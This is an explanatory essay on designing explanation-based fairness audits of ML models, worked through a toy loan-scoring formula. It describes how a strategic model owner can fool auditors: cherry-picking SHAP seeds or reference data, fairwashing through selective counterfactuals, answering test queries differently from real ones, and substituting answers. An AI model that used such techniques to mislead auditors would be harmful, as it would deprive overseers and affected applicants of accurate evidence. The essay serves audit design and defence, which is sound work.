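# Designing explanation-based audits that resist a strategic model owner

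## What an explanation audit is and what the model's owner controls

An explanation-based audit judges a machine-learning model partly by explanations of its decisions. The model usually sorts people, for example by granting or refusing loans, shortlisting job applicants, or estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Many legal systems forbid basing such decisions on race, sex or another protected attribute, and the outcome alone does not reveal what a decision was based on. The auditor, who tests the model on behalf of a regulator, the public or a customer, therefore asks for explanations as well as outcomes.

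In an explanation audit, the model receives a case, such as a loan application that lists income, debts and postcode, and returns a decision. An explanation method then gives each input feature a score for its part in that decision (a feature attribution). The auditor checks the scores for a forbidden ground, such as race or a feature that may stand in for it, like postcode, and looks for a pattern over a few hundred cases.

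Explanations can reveal faults that an accuracy figure does not show. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity and got 94% of held-out posts right. Explanations of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. But the people who ran that test wanted to find the classifier's faults. In a regulatory audit, the party that controls the model (the model owner) has an interest in the result, and may also run the explanation software and supply the data.

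### A lender with a gap to explain

Take a hypothetical lender that receives 1,000 applications, 500 from each of two groups. It approves 300 applicants from the first group and 200 from the second. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the difference between them, 0.20, is the demographic parity gap. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write demographic parity as the condition

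P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

where Ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision and A is the protected attribute. The gap measures how far apart the two sides are.

A gap of 0.20 can have different causes. The lender may be marking down the second group because of group membership, or the second group may carry more debt and the model may treat debt alike for everyone. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the lender treats the groups equally, either. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants, identical except for their group, who both get the loan although the model penalises one of them more severely for debt. An explanation should show how the model treats each group, which can't be determined from the counts alone.

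### How the scores come about

Suppose the lender's model is a points formula, much simpler than any real credit model and much more candid:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 10 × group

Income and debt are in thousands, group is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, and the lender approves anyone with 28 points or more. An applicant from the second group with an income of 48 and debts of 11 scores 23 and gets no loan. The same application from the first group would score 33.

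Gradient attribution measures how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, give its basic form as g(f, x) = ∇ₓf(x), the vector of the model's slopes at the input x. The lender's model has slopes of 0.5, −1 and −10 for every applicant, while a neural network's slopes vary from one input to the next. The method needs a model whose output is smooth enough to have slopes, and computing them exactly normally requires access to the model's internals.

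SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. The features are the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Write v(S) for the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known, and n for the number of features. The score of feature i is then

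φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output shifts when feature i appears, and average that shift over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scoring has three properties together. The scores add up to the output being explained, once the average output is counted in; a missing feature scores nothing; and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes never loses score by it. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so software usually approximates the sum.

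For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 50, average debts of 12 and an average group value of 0.5. The refused applicant's scores are then −1 for income, +1 for debt and −5 for group. They sum to −5, the difference between the applicant's score of 23 and the average score of 28. An auditor can see from the −5 for group that the model used the forbidden ground. The averages come from the reference data, the inputs against which the method compares the case, so whoever picks the reference data influences the scores.

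LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, never looks inside the model. It creates perturbed inputs, artificial variants of the case with some of its features removed, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple model g to the answers. The explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

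Here z is a perturbed input, z′ is its simplified form (a record of which features are present), and πₓ(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original case. Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features g may use. The auditor sees the list of weights in g.

The two methods are more closely related than they look. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's designers chose its distance weights by rule of thumb, and that a specific alternative makes the same regression return Shapley values. Both methods usually query the model on inputs that no applicant submitted. This matters a good deal when the owner has something to hide, because a model may respond differently to such inputs than to real ones.

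### Four points of control, and what answers each

Baniecki and Biecek sort the known ways of corrupting an explanation by whether they change the data, the model or the explanation itself. The owner of an audited live service controls four things, which are these three and how the service behaves after the audit ends.

The owner controls the model. An auditor who can only send queries learns only what the model returns for the test inputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's output on the test cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. Auditors can guard against this with deeper access to the model and with distribution checks, which confirm that the test inputs resemble the applications real people send.

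The owner may also control the explanation method, such as LIME, SHAP or gradients, and its settings, such as the number of perturbed inputs, how quickly their weight falls with distance, and how many features the explanation may mention. The choice matters even for the toy lender, where the gradient for group is −10 for every applicant, but the SHAP score is −5 for a member of the second group and +5 for a member of the first. Neither result is wrong, since they measure different things. But an owner who can try several methods in private can hand over only the most flattering output. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the method and the settings.

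The owner can also control the data shown to the auditor. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, discusses the arrangement in which the model owner alone holds the data and passes a subsample to the outside auditor. This arrangement can look natural because of privacy law, but it lets the owner decide which cases the auditor explains and which reference data the explanation uses. The auditor should instead draw the sample or obtain it from a source that the owner does not run.

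Last, the owner controls which model makes decisions after the audit. Popoola and Sheppard observe that SHAP and LIME, which use only a model's outputs, cannot detect that the audited model differs from the deployed one. Refining the explanation does not help with this, but it helps if the owner publishes a commitment, a cryptographic string that fixes a model without revealing it, and proves that later decisions came from that model.

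An outcome test differs somewhat from these safeguards because it examines the decisions and ignores the reasons. The lender's counts of 300 and 200 approvals stay the same whatever any attribution method returns. The test still depends on honest data and on the audited model being the one in use, and an owner who controls those can distort a count as easily as an explanation.

The field defines "deeper access" in several ways. Casper and colleagues take their terms from software testing. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole system, including its weights, internal activations and gradients, and train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as a view of some activations or of the probabilities behind an output. They also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source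 code, documentation and the developer's own test results. LIME and SHAP need only black-box access, which is a large part of their appeal to auditors.

Later papers use the same terms with different meanings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as levels that each include the one before, and treats outside-the-box access separately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines levels that combine access to the model with information about it, from AL1 (queries and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) departs further from earlier usage. It defines grey-box access as access to logs, prompts and records of tool use without any view of the model's internals, which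 is roughly what a company has when it deploys somebody else's model. An auditor with "grey-box access" may therefore have seen activations or not, so the label is of little use without a list of what the auditor could inspect.

### Fairwashing

Published work has shown that explanations can hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. This is called fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair through selected or manipulated explanations or audit evidence.

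Fairwashing does not require a false statement. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank tells a refused applicant that double the income would have secured the loan, when it could have said that membership of the other group would have done so. The toy lender can do the same. It can truthfully write to its refused applicant, who has 23 points, that an income of 58 instead of 48 would have raised the score to 28, and leave out that an applicant from the first group got the loan with an income of 48. The refused applicant then has no grounds to contest the decision, which is the harm the paper stresses.

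In the diesel emissions scandal of 2015, Volkswagen was found to have sold millions of cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the exhaust controls fully only during them. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The inspectors' instruments correctly measured what the cars emitted in the laboratory. An explanation audit can fail in the same way when the auditor applies a sound method to model behaviour that real applicants never encounter.

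The diesel analogy does not extend to the reasons for a decision. Researchers exposed the diesel software by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. An auditor can similarly count a lender's approvals among real applicants, but cannot directly measure why the deployed model refused someone. An auditor who wants reasons therefore has to rely on a method that the owner may be able to influence.

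Popoola and Sheppard conclude from this that, for any explanation method that works by queries alone, there is a fair model and an unfair model to which it gives identical explanations, and that such methods are therefore "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". The core of the argument is sound, because a model can match a fair one on every input the auditor tries and differ elsewhere. But their proposition covers all possible inputs, while the proof they sketch covers only the auditor's queries, and the safeguards rely on that difference. If the queries are real applications that the owner cannot tell apart from the rest, a model that behaves well on them must also behave well on many others. Their argument also implies that a purely explanation-based audit gives an upper bound on fairness, not the lower bound they claim, since a model that passes may be much less fair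 than it looks.

### Unreliable is not the same as strategic

Many explanations mislead without anyone intending them to. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces uncertainty in LIME's scores to the method's random sampling of perturbed inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Errors can also make a fair model look unfair, as in work cited by Ferry and colleagues where explanations wrongly suggested that such a model's decisions relied on sensitive features.

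When explanations are unreliable but not manipulated, the auditor can use ordinary statistical remedies, such as drawing more samples, repeating the run, or measuring how closely the simple model tracks the real one and discarding explanations that track it badly. These remedies do little against a strategic owner and can make matters worse. If the model behaves differently on the inputs that the method uses, drawing ten times as many of them makes the wrong answer more precise.

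It is hard to tell from outside whether an error in an explanation is honest or deliberate, because honest errors are not always random. Popoola and Sheppard report studies in which explanations were less faithful for minority patients, whom the training data often under-represented. A consistent bias therefore does not prove intent, and an owner caught with a flattering explanation can claim the error was honest. The safeguards against a strategic owner work without establishing intent, by removing the owner's control over the choice of method, data and model before the audit starts.

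## How much access to the model the auditor needs

An auditor who cannot look inside the model, or even choose its inputs, can still compare the owner's decisions with the owner's explanations. Suppose a consumer group collects several hundred letters from the lender, each with the application, the decision and the reason. In one letter, the lender gives debts above 20 as the reason for refusal. Another shows that an applicant with a similar income and debts of 25 got the loan. The reason in the first letter is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete. An owner has little reason to refuse this check, because it uses only what applicants already receive.

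### Checking explanations against decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases such a check needs. The paper studies models that choose between two decisions and defines a local explanation of the model f at a case x as a pair (Rₓ, gₓ). Rₓ is a region of inputs that contains x, and gₓ is a simple rule meant to reproduce the model's decisions throughout that region. The lender's letter fits this form if its reason amounts to "among applicants with incomes between 40 and 60, we refuse those with debts above 20".

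The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the rule and the model disagree:

L(E, f, x) = Pr[gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ]

Here E is the explainer, the procedure that produces a region and a rule for every case. x′ is another case drawn at random from the population of real applicants. If 60 applicants fall in the region and the rule gets 3 of them wrong, the auditor estimates a local loss of 0.05.

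To grade the explainer as a whole, the auditor sets a threshold γ and measures the share of cases whose local loss reaches it. This is the explainability loss:

L_γ(E, f) = Pr[L(E, f, x) ≥ γ]

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer it to a plain average, which could not tell a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

They also need a measure of how large the regions are. The local mass is the probability that a random case falls inside the region:

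Λ(E, f, x) = Pr[x′ ∈ Rₓ]

The smallest local mass that an explainer produces for any case is its locality, λ.

In this framework, the auditor receives n random cases, with their decisions and explanations, and estimates the explainability loss. The estimate may have a relative error of up to ε₁ in the threshold γ and an error of up to ε₂ in the share of bad explanations. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must therefore lie between the explainability loss at threshold γ(1 + ε₁), minus ε₂, and the loss at threshold γ(1 − ε₁), plus ε₂.

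The good news is an upper bound. Some auditing procedure succeeds with at most

n = Õ(1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²))

cases, where Õ means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The procedure splits the cases in two and uses one half to test the explanations of the other half. The term 1/ε₂² covers the number of explanations to test, and the rest ensures that enough other cases fall inside each region. Take regions that each hold at least a tenth of all applicants (λ = 0.1), with γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = 0.05. The formula gives 400 + 4,000 = 4,400 cases before the omitted factors. The lender with 1,000 applications falls short of that, but a large bank would not.

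The lower bound is less encouraging. For every auditor, however clever, there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the estimate is inaccurate with probability at least 1/3 whenever

n ≤ c₀ / (m · λ^(1 − c₁m)), where m = max(ε₁, ε₂)

and c₀ and c₁ are fixed positive constants. The result holds for tolerances below 1/48, a threshold γ below 1/3 and a λ smaller than ε₂². It also requires data with some feature, such as an exactly measured income, on which two applicants practically never coincide. Since m is small, the exponent is close to 1, and the number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. An owner who halves the size of the regions nearly doubles the auditor's work.

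This is a worst-case result with loose constants. The proof uses 1/2592 for c₀ and 8 for c₁, so with tolerances of 0.01 and regions that hold one case in a million, the lower bound it proves is at most about 13,000 cases. In practice, the auditor has problems much sooner, for a simpler reason.

### Why other cases almost never fall inside the region

Suppose the lender records 20 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and each explanation covers half the range of every feature. A random applicant falls inside a given explanation's region only if all 20 of their feature values are in the covered halves, which has a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

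| Features | Local mass of the region | Other applicants inside it, out of 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | about 250 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | about 31 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 0.001 |

With 20 features, the auditor can compare almost nothing. Across all 1,000 explanations, the auditor can expect to find an applicant in another applicant's region only about once. The auditor would need about 31 million applications to find 30 other applicants in a single region.

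Real features are not independent. People with high incomes tend to have larger loans and better addresses, so real applicants cluster and local masses are larger than in the table. Local mass also depends on the region's shape. A region that covers 90% of each range instead of half holds about 12% of applicants, and a rule that restricts only three features to half their range holds an eighth of them, however many other features there are. Anchors, a later method from LIME's designers, searches for regions that are as large as possible, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider it auditable on small tables. They expect gradient methods and LIME to do badly on images, where an explanation fits one picture and hardly any other natural picture falls near it.

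The owner decides how large the regions are. If a region contains only the applicant, its rule is always right and explains nothing. An auditor could insist on a minimum local mass, but some models have no accurate explanation of that size. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. They prove that for a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that consists of a ball and a straight dividing line has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that mass is less than one in a billion, so an honest owner of such a model would fail a minimum-mass requirement.

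None of this covers SHAP, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude from the framework because Shapley-based scores come with no region and no local rule. An auditor can confirm that the refused applicant's scores add up to −5, as they should, but scores of −5 for income and zero for everything else would also add up to −5.

Even where the check works, it can miss a model that treats groups differently. The toy lender could divide its applicants by group and explain each half separately. The rule for the first group would be "approve if half the income minus the debt is at least 8", and for the second group the threshold would be 18. Both rules are exactly right, each region holds half of all applicants, and neither rule mentions group. An auditor who tests each rule against the decisions in its own region finds no errors, and must compare the regions to see that the second group's threshold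 is ten points higher. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call a low explainability loss necessary but not sufficient for trust.

True explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) finds that the reduction varies enormously with the explanation method and the family of models. Its worst-case results are discouraging, but in its experiments every type of explanation tried clearly reduced the average number of queries. The analysis leaves approximate or incorrect explanations for later work, although those are the kind a strategic owner would supply.

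Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a group of users can never audit explanations, and that auditing requires an auditor with more access to the model. Their conclusion seems right for models with dozens of features or more, but "never" is too strong for a short application form with a rule-based explanation, as their own remarks on Anchors imply.

### What the weights make possible

Letting the auditor choose the inputs removes part of the difficulty. Instead of waiting for applicants to fall in a region, the auditor can make up 1,000 applications inside it and count how often the rule fails. This estimates the local loss to within about three percentage points, however small the local mass, provided the made-up applications resemble the real ones in that region. But the owner still answers every query and may notice 1,000 nearly identical applications arriving in an afternoon. An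 auditor who has the weights can run the model without the owner, so the owner learns nothing about the tests and cannot change the answers.

Casper and colleagues were the first to make the full case for giving auditors access to a model's weights and activations. They point out that any finite set of queries has limits, and that an auditor who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot test its parts separately, for example the model without its output filter. Of the things that access to weights and activations allows, three matter most for an explanation audit.

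An auditor with the weights can compute the explanations directly. Without them, the auditor has to query the owner's service. If the service returns a numerical score, estimating the slopes of a model with 20 features takes 21 queries per applicant, one for the original application and one for each slightly altered feature. If the service returns only "approve" or "refuse", small alterations usually change nothing and the method fails. With the weights, software calculates all 20 slopes exactly in one pass. The auditor also chooses the reference data, and nobody can edit the scores before they reach the auditor.

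An owner might return the decision for a different application from the one the auditor sent. An auditor with the weights can also check for this by running the application again and comparing the decisions. Activations alone give weaker evidence, because the auditor can only judge whether they look as if they came from that application.

Gradients also help the auditor search for failures. Suppose the auditor wants to find the applicant for whom changing only the group makes the largest difference. The auditor starts from a real application, uses gradients to calculate how small changes in income, debt and every other feature would affect that difference, changes the application slightly in the direction that increases the difference, and repeats. In the toy lender the difference is 10 points for everyone, so there is no worse case to find. A neural network, however, may treat the groups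 alike for typical applicants and very differently for young applicants with high debts, and a random sample of a few hundred applicants may include none of these. Casper and colleagues report that gradient-guided search finds failures in image models far more effectively than unguided search, and that many query-only methods are indirect attempts to estimate the same gradients. The advantage is smaller on language models, because text consists of separate words and can't change by small steps. The search may also end at an applicant who could not exist, so the auditor has to check that the result is realistic before reporting it.

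Evidence from inside a model can sometimes support a claim that the model lacks a capability, which outputs alone cannot do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and look for flattery, but one with access to activations can train a classifier to tell conservative from liberal users by the model's internal state. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably does not represent the distinction and so cannot adapt to it. This inference depends on how thorough the search was, since a better classifier might have succeeded. A successful classifier would not prove that the model adapts its answers, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it.

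Practice has changed little since that case appeared in 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* still describes black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and architectures, and that outside researchers often rely on queries while internal teams may have full access. The exceptions are developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek that publish the weights of some models.

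### Measuring what access is worth

The arguments for access rest mostly on what auditors could do with it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what access adds and compares it with what more queries and more computing power add.

They simulate the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, that estimates the property in question from whatever the auditor could obtain. They train the probe repeatedly, varying its access, data and compute. Access starts with the model's decision alone, then adds the raw score behind it, then the hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Data is measured by the number of queries, and compute by the number of parameters in the probe. The results show which combinations perform equally well, and so whether an auditor who is refused one resource can make up for it with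 another. Because a better probe might always exist, each result is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources.

In the first experiment, the auditor estimates a demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier takes five inputs, including a binary protected attribute, and has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. To obtain a wide range of gaps, they penalised the gap when training some classifiers and rewarded it when training others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 new ones. Each estimate used a classifier's outputs for between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

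Access made little difference here, reducing the average error of the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large probe, the decisions alone gave quite accurate estimates.

Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain everything the auditor needs. The number of applicants sampled limits the estimate's accuracy. The toy lender's true gap is 0.20, but an auditor who counts approvals among two applicants from each group can only estimate it as 0, 0.5 or 1. With 50 applicants from each group, the standard error is still about 0.10, half the size of the gap. With 500 from each, it falls to about 0.03. Access to the model's hidden layers does little to reduce this error.

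All the answers in that experiment were honest. In the second experiment, the simulated owner sometimes replaces the model's answer to a query with its answer to a similar input that gets the opposite decision. The probe takes one query and one reported answer and predicts whether they belong together. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 new classifiers of the same shape for this experiment and set aside about 240 of them for the test. They score the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1.

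The probe scored about 0.50 when it saw only the model's decisions, whatever its size and however much data it had. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input preserves input details that later layers discard. In a variant where the owner chose the substitute input less carefully, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection, so the value of each layer depends on how skilful the owner is.

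These gains add up to an average AUROC of about 0.69. That average includes runs with very little data, and the best combinations do better, but at 0.69 the probe ranks roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. This evidence is too weak for a regulator to accuse an owner of falsifying a particular answer, but an auditor with thousands of answers might still notice that too many look suspicious.

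More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier and very little after that. The 100 queries went to each of the roughly 1,050 classifiers used to train the probe, and the researchers knew which answers were false. No auditor of a bank has a thousand comparable models with labelled manipulations to train a probe on, so the figure doesn't show how many queries a real audit needs. The plateau's position is also approximate, because the experiment tried only 1, 10, 100, 700 and 1,400 queries.

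### How far small classifiers support general claims

A classifier of this shape has 865 parameters. The largest probe in the manipulation experiment had about 100,000, over a hundred times as many as the model it examined, and in the fairness experiment the ratio exceeded two hundred. An auditor of a large commercial model can only train probes that are smaller than the model. The finding that extra compute rarely helps to detect manipulation is therefore weak evidence about such models.

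The chance-level result from decisions alone is also partly due to the set-up. Each classifier learned its own random labelling of its inputs, so neither decision was more plausible than the other for a given input. An auditor of a real lender knows that higher income usually helps, and would find it odd, even without internal evidence, if the service refused a debt-free applicant with a large salary and approved one deep in debt. Real decisions therefore carry somewhat more information than the synthetic ones, although they would reveal little if the owner changed only borderline cases.

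The reasoning behind the two results does carry over. At any scale, a difference between approval rates is a property of the outputs, and a single "yes" or "no" contains almost no information about the input that produced it. The figures for each layer and the point at which more data stops helping do not carry over, and Goyal and colleagues state that their curves do not represent all possible ones. A third experiment, on lie detection in language models of up to 72 billion parameters, produced yet another pattern.

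The hidden layers in the manipulation experiment were also genuine, since the simulated owner passed on real, unaltered activations for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that many consistent layers are harder to fake than a single decision, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not test access to the weights, which would let the auditor rerun the query. The experiment therefore covers an intermediate arrangement in which the owner hands over activations but keeps the model. This puts the auditor in a much better position than seeing decisions alone, but a much worse one than having the weights.

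### The case against asking for more

Owners have reasons to refuse auditors deeper access. The weights of a large model are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and training data may contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary query access has allowed outsiders to extract training data and infer characteristics of a model. Casper and colleagues suggest that owners may also fear what a thorough auditor would find, and the legal liability that could follow. They also report that Google, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2021, claimed that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The first experiment suggests that it is defensible when an audit measures approval rates, but it is wrong when an audit examines the reasons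 for the model's decisions.

Auditors can inspect a model without taking a copy of it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors use an interface to run any analysis they like on the owner's servers but cannot copy the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model with mock data, then submits them to run on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the owner's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, which already apply to financial auditors, would discourage leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds "clean teams", people who may see confidential material but have no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

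Some requests will still be contentious. Showing an auditor a few of the weights poses very little risk, but some combinations of weights and activations that look harmless would let a skilled person reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which the owner can object to a particular request and a third party decides.

Running the auditor's code on the owner's servers protects the owner, but it also lets the owner alter the results. The auditor sees gradients and activations but must trust that they come from the right model. A secure room with a machine the auditor controls avoids this problem, and cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as claimed may also avoid it.

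Le Merrer and Tredan (2026), in *Fade to grey*, raise a deeper objection to relying on inside knowledge. A method that only uses queries works on any model, but one that uses inside knowledge has to be fitted to its target, which takes a lot of work when platforms constantly change their models. The knowledge also usually comes from the owner, and each assumption the auditor adds gives the owner another opportunity for manipulation, which Le Merrer and Tredan call a larger "audit attack surface". If the owner declares that its model belongs to a certain family, such as small decision trees, the auditor can design a much more efficient test, but the test's guarantee is worthless if the declaration is false. Many supposedly black-box audits already depend on such assumptions, for instance that the auditor's test data follow the same distribution as the training data.

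Le Merrer and Tredan rate black-box audits as highly manipulable and wasteful of queries, and note that outsiders work this way because they have to. They advise auditors to assume as little as possible about the model and to verify every disclosure by outside means, such as a legal power to inspect the owner's servers.

A model owner could supply the wrong weights or make false declarations about the model, but the weights are easier to check. The auditor can collect real decisions from applicants, run the same applications through the supplied model and compare the results. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the supplied and live models disagree on fewer than 1% of cases. The auditor can't check a statement about the training data this way. Even when the decisions match, discrimination could occur in the remaining 1% of cases, and the owner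 may replace the model the next day. How much the auditor must tailor the analysis to each model depends on the method. Software computes gradients in the same way for almost any neural network, while a detailed study of a model's inner mechanisms may have to start again with each new version.

### Genuine weights and misleading explanations

Even if all these problems are solved and the auditor has the weights of the model in use, the explanations can still mislead.

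An explanation method summarises one aspect of a model, and the auditor may be looking at the wrong one. Suppose an auditor takes the gradient of the toy lender's final decision instead of its score. The decision is 1 above 28 points and 0 below, so a slight change in any feature almost never alters it, and the gradient is zero for income, debt and group. No feature then appears to affect the decision, even though the weights are genuine and the calculation is correct. An auditor with the weights can at least see that the decision is based on a score and take the gradient of that score, which is −10 for group. In a large network, the right quantity to examine is seldom so obvious.

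The owner also trained the model, possibly with the auditor's method in mind. Two functions can give the same output on every real application and still have quite different gradients there, so the owner may be able to change the gradients without changing the decisions. Access to the weights does not prevent this, because the misleading behaviour is part of the model, but it does let the auditor apply several unrelated methods and check whether their results agree.

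An auditor can't tell from the weights alone whether one feature is a proxy for another. Suppose a lender removed group from its formula and added postcode, which matches group nine times out of ten. Every explanation would correctly give group a score of zero. To discover that postcode is a proxy for group, the auditor needs data on who lives where, which no amount of access to the model provides.

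Casper and colleagues describe white-box and thorough outside-the-box access as "necessary but not sufficient" for a rigorous audit. Such access is clearly not sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on the question. An auditor can produce an honest count of approvals without the model's weights, but would find it hard to defend a claim about the reasons for those approvals without them.

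An auditor with internal evidence also has to show that the evidence affected the conclusion. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes a useful way to check this in audit reports written with the help of a language model. Its internal evidence comes from fixed interpretability tools applied to Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Across 60 cases, the study compares reports based on outputs, on internal evidence and on both. As a control, it also includes reports based on internal evidence in the usual format but from the wrong case. If those reports look as well supported as the others, the content of the internal evidence did not affect the conclusions. The study does not treat its evidence entries as trusted explanations or claim that white-box access improves audits in general.

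## Letting the auditor choose the explanation method and the data

An auditor who has a model's genuine weights must still choose an explanation method, its settings and the data to run it on. Each choice can change the result, even though the model stays the same.

### One decision, many explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a model on census records to predict income, then explained its prediction for one person with four methods. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to the ninth. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision, as when the toy lender writes that an income of 58 would have secured the loan. For each person in a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more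 than 100 counterfactuals, all true.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which gave the problem its name, reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work.

The choice of model also affects the explanations, even between models that make nearly the same decisions. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared a linear regression with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. An owner can therefore influence the explanations by choosing among equally accurate models.

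Running the same software twice sometimes produces different explanations of the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses an applicant a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run ranks the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The difference comes from the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws. SHAP software usually compares the applicant with a small random sample of the reference data, and a new seed produces a new sample.

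Hwang and colleagues measured how common this is by explaining predictions on four datasets of 392 to 45,960 records. They ran SHAP five times for each case, with 100 reference records per run, and compared every pair of runs. They counted a pair as disagreeing if its top three features differed by more than a benchmark they set by randomly perturbing a common ranking. With the least stable model, a neural network, 24% to 30% of pairs disagreed on three of the datasets. On the fourth, a large set of consumer credit records, 49% of pairs disagreed, and even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs. The problem can also be mild, since the leading feature kept its place in about 96% of runs on the two smallest datasets.

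Measuring the distance between the full lists of scores, a common check, would have missed all this. When Hwang and colleagues did so, the share of pairs above the benchmark rounded to zero. Several features often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can reorder them. An auditor can see from the scores that the third and fourth features are almost tied, but an applicant can't see this from a refusal letter that lists three main reasons.

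If group membership appears among the top three reasons in 70% of runs, an owner who runs the software five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one list without it.

### What the applicant is compared with

Averaging over many seeds removes this randomness, but it does not remove the effect of the reference data. SHAP has to fill in the features it treats as unknown, and it takes their values from reference records. Hwang and colleagues write the expected output when only the features in the set S are known as

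v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)]

where x_S holds the applicant's own values for those features and Z_rest holds the remaining values from a random reference record Z. Different reference data therefore define a different quantity, and no amount of computing makes the two agree.

For example, in a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference average. Suppose such a model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying and has a weight of −0.3 on membership of the second group, coded as 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If half the reference records come from each group, the reference average is 0.5 and a member's score for this feature is −0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.15. If all the records come from the second group, the average is 1 and the member's score under the same model is −0.3 × (1 − 1) = 0.

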